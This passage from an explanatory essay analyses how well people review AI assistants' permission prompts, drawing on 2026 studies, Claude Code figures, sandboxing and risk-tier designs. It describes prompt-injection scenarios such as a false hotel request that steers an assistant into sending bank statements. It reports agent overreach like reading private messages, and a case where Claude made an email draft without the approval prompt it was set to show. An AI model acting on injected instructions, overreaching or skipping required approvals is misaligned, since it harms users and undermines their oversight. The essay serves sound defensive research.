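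How careful people said they were did not predict how many attacks they noticed. Before the tasks, 76% said they often checked AI output. In what appears to be the static-notice group, the detection rate was 8.26% among people who said they checked often and 8.22% among those who said they checked less often. Confidence in spotting problems made no clear difference either. People who had previously had trouble with an AI system, or weren't sure whether they had, still noticed only 9.5% of attacks, compared with 5.0% for those who hadn't.

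### Six ways to miss an attack

Li and colleagues used participants' comments to identify six patterns of thinking behind these failures. Comments are good evidence that people think in these ways, but not of how common each pattern is.

In "task-focused tunneling", people concentrate so hard on the job that they have no attention left for security. One IT professional had noticed no alerts because they were focused on solving problems. This is close to complacency in Parasuraman and Manzey's sense, except that the competing task is the one the assistant is helping with. In the hotel example, the user is thinking about whether she'll have a room on Friday, so she might read every word of the prompt and consider only whether it brings the booking closer.

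"Partial verification" means checking a few things and trusting the rest. One student checked the first few results, found that they matched, and trusted the assistant with the others. This works well for catching errors that affect everything, such as a wrong currency in every row of a table, but badly for catching a single harmful item. If one of sixty requests is harmful and the user checks only the first ten, she has a one-in-six chance of checking the harmful one, and no chance if an attacker waits until after the tenth. The same can happen within a single prompt. A user who looks only at the first file in the hotel request sees a passport scan, which a hotel might plausibly want, and never sees the bank statements.

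Professionals also check selectively. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 data analysts who first checked what the AI had done and then, if something looked wrong, whether the result made sense. This saves time, but a harmful request with a good explanation may never look wrong.

"Vigilance degradation" is a loss of caution after good experiences. One teacher used to think AI output needed checking two or three times, but decided after the experiment that it had been "just fine". However, every task contained an attack, and the attacks nearly always worked, so the teacher had probably seen some without recognising them.

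This makes experience a poor guide. Suppose one task in ten goes wrong and a user completes 20 tasks without seeing a problem. If she noticed every fault, this would happen only about 12% of the time, so she would have good reason to trust the assistant more. But if she notices just 8.6% of the faults, it would happen about 84% of the time, and she has learned almost nothing. If she grows more confident anyway, the cause is a mistake in reasoning rather than habituation, and she could make the same mistake even if every prompt looked different.

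A 40-minute session can't show how quickly vigilance declines, and Li and colleagues say that answering this would take research over weeks or months.

The other three patterns are more about attitudes to the assistant. In "utility override", people accept a security risk because the assistant is so useful. This can be reasonable if they understand the risk and decide that the time saved is worth it. "Algorithmic adherence" is the assumption that an assistant that performs well must also be safe. A user makes this mistake by trusting a request to send bank statements because the assistant has handled receipts well. In "transparency preference", people take security warnings as a sign that the system is trustworthy.

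Li and colleagues think the patterns reinforce one another. People find the assistant useful, check it less, see no problems, and finally hand over their judgment entirely. This is plausible, but they pieced the sequence together from different people's comments and did not observe anyone going through it.

### Warnings that reassure

Transparency preference may explain why many of the experiment's participants who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the attack said they trusted AI systems more afterwards. One IT professional said that the alert raised awareness of possible threats and so improved the "overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warning as evidence that someone was looking after them, rather than as a reason to doubt what was in front of them.

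Part of this increase could come from a change in who missed the attack. The alert helped some people notice it, and they were probably the more sceptical ones. Those who still missed it would then be more trusting, on average, than those who missed it under the static notice, even if the alert hadn't made anyone more trusting.

People can also be reassured when no warning appears. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that uses a second AI model to check a chatbot's answers and flag possible problems. The extension recorded 45 people's conversations for a week without showing any flags, then displayed flags in the second week. Average trust in chatbots hardly changed, from 3.27 to 3.20 on a five-point scale. Five people's trust rose, and four of them attributed this to reassurance from the extension or to answers it hadn't flagged. One participant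 reported feeling "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged".

Users can reasonably be somewhat reassured by the lack of a flag if the checker is good. If one answer in ten is wrong, and the checker flags 80% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, only about one unflagged answer in 32 is wrong. But an attacker who knows how the checker works may be able to avoid triggering it, in which case the lack of a flag should not reassure users.

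More of Elangovan and colleagues' participants became cautious than complacent. In a follow-up survey, 27 of the 45 described themselves as more careful with chatbots or less trusting of them. Yet on average they reported doing less of all five kinds of checking and questioning covered by the surveys, such as verifying important information elsewhere. The two surveys asked about different periods and there was no comparison group, so the extension may not have caused the decline.

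A much larger experiment found that warnings slightly lowered trust. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations less than people who saw no banner, depending on the banner's wording and the kind of trust. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect.

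The result may differ from Li and colleagues' because the banner in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment described a fault in the chatbot, while people could take a security alert as proof that a safeguard was working. Ibrahim and colleagues also compared everyone who saw a banner with everyone who didn't, which avoids bias from who was left in the group.

Trusting the chatbot less didn't make people resist its influence. Those who saw the explicit warnings were about as convinced they had been right in the conflict, and about as unwilling to make amends, as those who saw none. Flattery about a quarrel is a different kind of pressure from a request to send files, so the result may not apply to permission prompts. But it is a reason not to judge a warning by whether users say it made them more sceptical.

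### Alerts help less when checking is laborious

The benefit of the interrupting alert varied widely between tasks. Li and colleagues highlight four of them:

| Task | Noticed with static notice | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Transport comparison | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Their explanation is that an alert only tells people to check, and some things are harder to check than others. People can see at a glance that a letter is oddly formatted or a search result is wrong, but comparing travel options or judging whether an email is genuine takes detailed work. When the alert interrupted participants during such work, they often resorted to guessing.

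The groups were small. The alert percentages fit about 20 people per task, which would mean that eight noticed the problem with the cover letters and three noticed the one with the transport comparison. That gap could easily be chance. But the same people did both of those tasks, and another group did both the web search and the email task, so the difference within each pair can't come from one group being more careful than the other. Across the two pairs combined, 18 of 40 people noticed the problem in one task and six of 40 in the other, which is harder to attribute to chance.

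It is less certain that the effort of checking caused the difference. Li and colleagues didn't vary that effort alone, and the faults in the letters and search results may have been more visible. However, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites evidence that people rely on AI more when checking its output themselves takes a lot of effort.

An alert may fail in this way because reading a request is worthwhile only if p × d × L > c, where p is the chance that the request is harmful, d is the user's chance of spotting the problem, L is the loss it would cause, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a user values her time at $60 an hour and needs five minutes to check a request properly, so each check costs her $5. If only one request in 500 is harmful and the loss would be $200, even perfect checking would save her an average of 40 cents per request. An alert should make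 checking more worthwhile by raising p. If one alert in ten is correct, checking is worthwhile as long as she has more than a 25% chance of spotting the problem. But in a laborious task her chance may be lower, and then she has little reason to stop even if she believes the alert.

Participants had even less reason to stop because the inboxes and documents were simulated, so they had nothing of their own to lose. People whose real bank statements were at risk might check more carefully.

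The false hotel request is more like the email task than the cover letters, so if an alert only labels the request suspicious, the user still has to do most of the checking.

### Doubts about the comparisons

Li and colleagues write that they randomly assigned participants to the three warnings in groups of 101, 103 and 99, but their tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The results probably come from the unequal groups, because the overall noticing rate of 14.1% fits those sizes, while nearly equal groups would have produced a rate of about 17.8%.

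Simple random assignment to three equally likely groups would almost never put 183 of 303 people in one of them. Unequal groups aren't a problem in themselves, but if the researchers recruited some people later or moved them between groups, the people who saw the alert may have differed from the others in ways that affected what they noticed. The rise from 8.6% to 25.0% is large enough that the alert probably helped, but exactly how much is uncertain.

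The claim that experts do worse is much weaker. Professionals with IT or coding expertise noticed fewer attacks than other users under all three warnings: 6.8% against 9.6% with the static notice, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert. With either the reminder or the alert, noticing three more attacks would have put the professionals level or slightly ahead. With the static notice, they would have needed to notice six more.

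The professionals may also have faced attacks that were harder to spot, because Li and colleagues reserved the medical and programming tasks for people with relevant backgrounds. There is better evidence that people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed fewer attacks (4.6%, against 10.7% for everyone else), though the difference in tasks could have contributed to this too. The professionals' results do suggest that technical knowledge gave them no obvious advantage, which agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that automation bias affects experts too.

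Li and colleagues also argue that people know which tasks are risky but don't act on that knowledge. Participants rated the medical task the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. But the questionnaire for the cover-letter task revealed the manipulation before asking how severe it was. If the medical questionnaire did the same, the rating shows only that participants took the problem seriously once they knew about it.

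The experiment measured whether people noticed something wrong with an assistant's output, not whether they would have refused a permission. A user might approve a request that makes her uneasy because she needs the room, or refuse one without noticing an attack because she never sends bank statements to anyone. Users also see a permission prompt before a single action and must decide whether to allow it, whereas these participants had to spot a fault without being asked to look for one. The 8.6% is therefore not an estimate of how often people would block a harmful request, which a separate experiment with 1,053 people addresses more directly.

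## How well people review an assistant's requests

Someone who reviews permission prompts can mistakenly allow a harmful action or refuse a harmless one. In 2026, several studies measured how often people make the first mistake with prompts from AI assistants, and their results varied widely. People refused about one in seven harmful requests in one study and about three in five in another.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

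The lower figure comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester allowed it. No dangerous command ran, even when a tester allowed it.

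Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. With so many people, chance could account for an error of only about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also put the same commands to its automated reviewer, a model that decides in the user's place whether an action may run. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals are enough to work out how often the testers and the model agreed:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
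|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added almost nothing as a second check. Requiring approval from both the tester and the model would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937, raising the block rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the model blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the missed commands were probably harder for people to recognise too. A more attentive person who caught half of the model's misses would have raised the block rate to about 94%.

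Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Habituation would produce this decline, and so would a reasonable belief, after 50 harmless prompts, that the next one was harmless too. It's also possible that the testers who had answered 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared were those who had been clicking fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when to show the dangerous command, which would have ruled this out. But about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session, so a long run of earlier prompts can't be the main reason they missed it.

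A better reason may be that they had nothing to lose. A command that wrecks a test environment does the tester very little harm, so careful reading would hardly have been worth the effort. Some may even have reasoned that a research company wouldn't let them do any damage. If so, the same people would protect their own files better than the 13.6% figure implies. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

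It is also unclear how much the testers knew about commands. Anthropic describes them as "professional testers" in its text but as "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison quotes. Someone who didn't understand the command would have had little chance of spotting the danger, however carefully they read it.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was making its automated reviewer the default. In its article, Anthropic doesn't list the commands or report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. Without that rate, it is hard to know whether the testers were judging the requests at all. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at the same rate, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, so at least some of them were reading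 the prompts.

### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Anthropic takes the August figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it also says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything. If one prompt in 500 is harmful, she would approve 998 of every 1,000. Claude Code's users approve 970, so at least 28 of their 30 refusals would be of harmless requests, perhaps because they disliked the assistant's approach or had changed their minds. Two users could each refuse 30 prompts in 1,000 and protect themselves very differently. One might refuse both harmful requests, while the other, refusing at random, would have a 6% chance of refusing at least one.

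The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Refusals fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. Users may have been paying less attention, the assistant may have been making fewer bad requests, or the users who refused most often may have switched to the automated reviewer, which Anthropic introduced in March.

People who approve many requests may also be supervising in another way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code, in which new users let the assistant run without asking in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something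 goes wrong. That works only for changes a user can undo. Users do object to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code shows them.

An approval rate is a poor substitute for a block rate. To measure a block rate, someone must first decide which requests a user should refuse.

### Ordinary users supervising a simulated day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a scripted day. The assistant sorted an inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and tidied up their travel plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages.

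Participants used one of three permission designs:

- In the first group, 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- In the second, 44 people had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to them.
- In the third, 35 people began by writing standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For each category they chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never".

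People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. The figure was 53.9% with the automated reviewer and about 40% with standing rules. The averages conceal a wide spread between actions:

| Overreach | Approved when reviewing everything | Approved with automated reviewer | Approved when a rule said "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
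| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Nearly everyone allowed the phone call, which sounds like something a good assistant might do. Excluding the call, the people who reviewed everything blocked 68% of the overreach.

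An approval in this study isn't always a mistake. Nobody had asked for the travel insurance, but some participants may have been pleased to get it for $12. But people also approved things they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, they had answered questions about what an assistant should do unasked, such as reading their messages to fill in details. In the group with standing rules, 56 of the later prompts concerned actions that participants had answered "never" to, and they approved 24 of these. Yan points out that they may have reconsidered once they saw the particular case.

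The people who reviewed everything told the two kinds of action apart quite well, refusing about 60% of the overreach but only 6% of the necessary actions. They spent about eight seconds on each prompt. At that pace, the invented user with sixty prompts a day would spend eight minutes a day reviewing them.

The automated reviewer sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so a person approved every one that went through. Overreach made up seven of the ten prompts these participants saw, compared with seven of 18 for the first group, who saw every action. They also knew that the assistant would ask only about actions it was unsure of. Both facts should have made them more suspicious, but they blocked no more overreach than the first group did. The difference between the groups, about six percentage points, is small enough to be chance.

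### Rules that mostly said "ask"

Standing rules are supposed to settle a decision before the user is busy or tired. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules (81%) to "ask", which postpones the decision until the assistant makes a request. They set 16 to "never" and 10 to allow the action automatically.

As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions reached participants as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of them. Their "never" rules blocked another 31, and only 15 ran automatically. So the group was poorly protected mainly because its members approved overreach when prompted. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for people who reviewed everything, but they didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing rules was included.

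Strangely, these people approved 67% of the overreach they saw, while people who reviewed everything approved 40%. This could be partly because the most cautious participants had written "never" and so saw fewer prompts. But even if every action that didn't produce a prompt counted as a refusal, the group's approval rate would be 54%, and it would still be higher than the first group's for each of the seven actions, though only barely for the phone call. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already protected themselves, much as some participants in Li and colleagues' experiment found security alerts reassuring. Yan's data can't confirm this, and all three groups reported feeling similarly in control.

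Choosing "ask" was reasonable for someone who didn't know what the assistant would request. Three of the categories contained both necessary actions and overreach, so "never" could have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass. In the private-information category, "never" would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" and ten chose "never".

After Yan adjusted for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared, the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that reviewed everything, with a margin of error of 12 points. The gap between rules and the automated reviewer was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

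Yan was the study's only author and had no ethics board to review it. Yan assigned the first recruits at random but later added people only to the rules group, and these later recruits might have differed from the others. The gap was 25 points among the original recruits, which suggests the extra people didn't create it, but only 16 of those recruits had written rules. Yan had published the main outcomes and exclusion criteria in advance, which left less room to pick a favourable analysis. A bigger limitation is that the session took about 11 minutes on average, including the questionnaires, and didn't involve anyone's real money or messages.

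### Why people blocked 14% in one study and 60% in the other

Both results can be right because Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants faced very different tasks. Harmful requests were much rarer for the testers, who met one dangerous command among possibly dozens of routine prompts. In the visual-search experiments, reducing the share of displays containing a tool from half to 1% multiplied the odds of missing the tool. If rarity multiplied the odds of missing a harmful request by the same factor, Yan's 59.6% detection rate would fall to about 21%.

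That is a rough calculation from pictures of tools, but it suggests that rarity could account for much of the gap. The automated-reviewer group is some evidence against this, because overreach made up 70% of its prompts, compared with 39% in the other group, and people blocked no more of it. Rarity may matter only when harmful requests are much less common than in either group.

The studies also gave people different jobs. Yan's participants only had to make decisions about the assistant's actions, "like supervising a new assistant", and earlier questions had introduced the idea of an assistant that reads messages or publishes posts without being asked. Anthropic's testers believed they were there to work on code, and the prompts interrupted them. This difference could easily matter as much as rarity, and it makes the testers more like real users.

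Wording is another likely cause. Anyone can understand "Read your private messages", but a typed command means nothing to a person who doesn't know the language. People can still do reasonably well with commands when they are looking for threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from a short browser game in which players approve or deny a programming assistant's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught 66% of them, which is close to Yan's figure for plain descriptions.

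Players missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands, but 35% of those that went beyond the task, for example by reading stored credentials. They did worst when a harmful script had a familiar name, missing 53% of these attacks compared with 28% of similar ones, even though a log just above the prompt showed what the script contained. Wording made a large difference, but even the 53% miss rate was far below the 86% of testers who approved Anthropic's clearly dangerous commands.

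The players weren't a random sample, and many came from a forum for programmers. They also blocked many harmless commands, including 45% of requests to clear out old build files. A user who refused that much real work would probably soon turn the prompts off. Only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

Other differences explain less of the gap. Anthropic's longer sessions can't account for much of it, because testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even when they appeared early. Professional testers should have been better than the public at judging commands, so expertise probably makes the gap harder to explain. Neither group had anything of its own at risk. The dangerous commands would have done far more damage than an unwanted lounge pass, so the testers ought to have been more careful.

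None of these studies kept the requests the same while changing rarity, wording, the person's task or the stakes one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes. This matters for the false hotel request, which resembles Yan's prompts in some ways and Anthropic's in others. It uses ordinary language, but it is the only harmful request in a busy day. Its explanation is also a lie, and neither study tested false explanations.

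### What developers say they do

Surveys can show how people think they deal with prompts, but they can't measure how many harmful requests people block. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and used their answers to design a survey. Of the 115 respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions. They were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

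About 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. They could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

People may overstate how careful they are. When asked a more general question, 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, many more than said they read the requests carefully.

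Most respondents said they read selectively. About 77% checked more closely when the assistant wanted to change or delete something or gain more privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. This is sensible when attention is limited and harmful requests look risky, but it gives little protection against a deniable request, which looks like an expected part of the task. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so software shouldn't assume the user wants it to approve such requests automatically in future.

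*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their assistants wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. Reading the finished code also can't reveal everything an assistant did, because a command can leak a password without changing the code.

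Developers who knew about the dangers of AI assistants did not seem to review requests more carefully. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving these assistants, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference persisted when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used the tools. Developers who give their assistants more freedom reported approving more actions without close review, and they may also run into more problems, which could explain the difference. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully.

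Developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to uncritically approve four kinds of action, including destructive commands and requests to read sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that inspecting changes gives developers something concrete to check, but developers who inspect changes may just be more careful people.

Reviews of finished code give another reason to be cautious about self-reports. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an assistant that sometimes introduced errors. They readily noticed errors that made a test fail visibly, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. A harmful permission request is usually silent in this sense, because nothing has gone wrong yet when the prompt appears.

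Records of real decisions also show people becoming more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI. Between their earlier and later reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which they asked for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. This could be habituation, but reviewers might also have learned which code to trust, or the code might have improved.

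### When the harm is real

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of programming assistants misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. They judged that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned the prompts off or set the software to approve actions automatically, so the 105 reports aren't all cases of someone reading a dangerous request and approving it. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. The two numbers add up to 111, so six reports must belong to both groups.

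The 31 uninformative prompts are a different failure from the one Anthropic measured. Some contained long commands that were hard to interpret, while others named a routine-looking set-up script without showing its contents. Even a perfectly attentive user could have approved these, because the information she needed wasn't on the screen. The 80 cases of automatic approval may be an indirect effect of too many prompts. Zhong and colleagues say users switch prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds per session.

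Public reports can't show how often users block harmful requests, because a user who refuses one has nothing to complain about. Of the 290 reports, 83 describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause harm. But the reports do show what can happen when review fails. Where the outcome was known, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, yet 40% of the cases involved a loss they couldn't fully recover from.

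Anthropic has also compared manual approval with its automated reviewer in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating the harm in each one and whether the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. Of those with the automated reviewer, 2.4% did.

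This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automated ones. About six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged automated ones would be serious cases, even though the percentage of flagged sessions that were serious was lower with the automated reviewer.

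Users also chose their own mode, and they may have preferred to approve actions themselves when the work was dangerous. Anthropic still recommends manual approval for high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more work that could cause serious harm, so they could look worse even if people reviewed each action as well as the model did.

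## Asking for permission less often

People review requests badly partly because so few of them are harmful, so removing harmless prompts should make the rest more worth reading. Suppose one prompt in 500 is harmful and a product removes 84% of the prompts, all of them harmless, which leaves one harmful prompt among 80. If careful reading catches 80% of harmful requests and each one that gets through costs the user $200, reading a prompt now saves her $2 on average instead of 32 cents, and still takes 33 cents' worth of her time.

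This works only if the harmful request is still among the 80. If the product lets that action run without a prompt, she has lost her chance to refuse it.

### Confining the assistant

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only certain files and servers. At that rate, a user who would have seen sixty prompts in a day would see about ten.

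In a sandbox, the user decides in advance which folders and websites the assistant may use. By default, the assistant can change files only in the current project folder, and its internet traffic passes through a separate program that allows connections only to approved sites. Commands within these limits run without a prompt, so the user has to decide only when the assistant tries to go beyond them. The operating system also applies the limits to any program that a command starts. This helps when a prompt names a script without showing its contents, because the sandbox limits the damage the script can do even if nobody has read it.

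The sandbox has to restrict both files and network access. With only file restrictions, a hijacked assistant can still send out whatever it can read, and with only network restrictions, it can tamper with the system and escape the sandbox.

Sandboxes fail mostly through the access they allow in order to be usable. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an assistant can still leak data it can read if it has any network access, and can still damage a project folder it is allowed to change. In one Claude Code configuration, the sandbox covers only typed commands, and connected outside tools run directly on the user's computer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs partly because of failures involving permitted outgoing connections.

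An email assistant is harder to confine than a programming assistant because its job is to contact other people. If the sandbox allows connections to the user's email provider, the assistant can send the folder of private documents to a stranger through that approved server. The 84% reduction therefore probably wouldn't carry over to an assistant that handles correspondence and travel.

A sandbox also can't prevent overreach inside its limits. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who gave an assistant access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Three interviewees said they paid less attention in a controlled environment. That is sensible for actions inside the sandbox, but dangerous if they pay as little attention to a request to leave it.

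### Asking only about actions that are hard to undo

Another approach is to sort actions into risk tiers, let the assistant take the low-risk ones without asking, and prompt the user about the rest. The company that makes the assistant usually does the sorting, so the user decides only on the riskier actions. Reversibility is a natural dividing line, because a mistake that the user can undo in a few seconds does little harm and isn't worth a prompt.

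Salerno and colleagues found that 98% of the developers they surveyed were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 69% were less willing to let an assistant delete files. They suggest that prompts should show whether and how the user can undo an action, since deleting a file that has a backup is very different from making a permanent change to the system.

However, 62% of respondents also said they would never give an assistant access to sensitive data. Reading a passport scan changes nothing on the computer, but if the scan then reaches a stranger, nobody can take it back. If a system treated all reading as low-risk, the assistant could collect everything a thief wanted without asking, and only the prompt before sending it could prevent the theft. Users also have to notice an action before they can undo it. A deleted file that stays recoverable for 30 days is safe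 only if the user notices it is gone within that time, and without a prompt she has less reason to check.

Sorting the actions is difficult too. Yan tested whether a language model could label tools by their consequences, using only each tool's name, description and list of inputs. On 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine the instructions, the model's labels for what a tool could do exactly matched the human labels 69% of the time, and the main action matched 90% of the time. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so ordinary ones should be easier to label. Labelling a dangerous tool as harmless is the more serious mistake, because it can remove a necessary prompt, while the opposite mistake only adds an unnecessary one. The descriptions also come from whoever made the tool, so the maker of a malicious travel add-on could describe it as harmless. Yan didn't test this.

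Even a correct label may be too coarse. The same email tool can send the hotel an arrival time or a passport scan, so the risk depends on the message's contents. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that screening that adapts to risk was the only method said to offer both few interruptions and high security. It was also the only one that no product had adopted.

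### Approving a whole plan

Some assistants write a plan and ask the user to approve it before they start. If a day's 60 permission requests belonged to six tasks, six plans could replace them. A user who spent two minutes on each plan would need 12 minutes, compared with 20 for reading every request carefully.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. However, they may have rejected many of those plans for being poor rather than unsafe, for example because the assistant had misunderstood the task or proposed too much work. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users don't approve plans by reflex, but it doesn't measure how many harmful plans they would catch.

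The main weakness of approving a plan in advance is that the user decides before the assistant has read anything. The thief's instructions are in an email that the assistant opens halfway through the job. If she has approved a plan to "send the hotel any documents it needs", that could cover her bank statements. A plan to send only her arrival time, to the address on her booking, would rule that out. But the more specific the plan, the more often the assistant will have to ask her again when something unexpected happens. The software also has to compare each action with the plan, because otherwise the assistant can depart from it.

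A few checkpoints during a task may be a reasonable compromise. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early error might already have spoiled the later work.

### Treating the user's own action as permission

Someone who presses the shutter button in a camera app obviously wants to take a picture, so a prompt asking whether the app may use the camera adds no information. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed treating the press itself as permission. The operating system supplies the button, and the app only provides a space for it. When the user presses it, the system lets that app take a picture without showing a prompt.

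An app must not be able to fake the user's consent. In the design, an app can't press the permission button itself or draw over it, and pressing a counterfeit button grants no permission. The real button works only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds. This stops an app from getting permission by making the button appear under a finger that is already on its way down.

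Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps and judged that only five needed permanent access to things such as text messages. They also found that the design would have prevented most known browser flaws involving access to users' data and devices (36 of 44 in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox). The design can still fail if an app tricks people into pressing the real button. Their example is a game of noughts and crosses in which the noughts are buttons that share the player's location.

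AI assistants are a harder case because the user writes one sentence and the assistant takes dozens of actions. Some of her own actions could still count as permission. If she attached her passport scan and picked the hotel from her address book, the software could limit the assistant to that file and that recipient, which would keep it from accessing her bank statements.

Other systems infer permission from what the user writes. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) can turn a user's sentence about seeing her July schedule into a formal permission, which she can correct before it takes effect. It can also infer permissions from a task or plan. These permissions can overlap, so removing one doesn't always end the access it gave.

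Inferring permission is riskier when the user doesn't get to check the result. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but it created one without showing an approval prompt. Claude's explanation, when asked, was that it had inferred permission from their request, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. They reproduced the problem at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026. A draft is harmless, and they had asked for one, but someone who chooses "Needs approval" is asking to see a prompt even for actions she has requested.

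### Standing rules written to stop the prompts

A standing rule lets users answer later requests in advance, but frequent prompts encourage them to make the rule too broad. Suppose a user's assistant keeps asking to run small Python programs. A rule that allows one exact command won't stop the prompt for the next program, while a rule that allows any Python program stops all of these prompts and is no harder to write. The more tired she is of prompts, the more attractive the broad rule becomes, even though it also allows programs that delete or upload her files.

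Anthropic's figures for Claude Code in June 2026 fit this explanation. Nearly half of active command-line users had a rule for shell commands, usually one that effectively allowed any command, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off.

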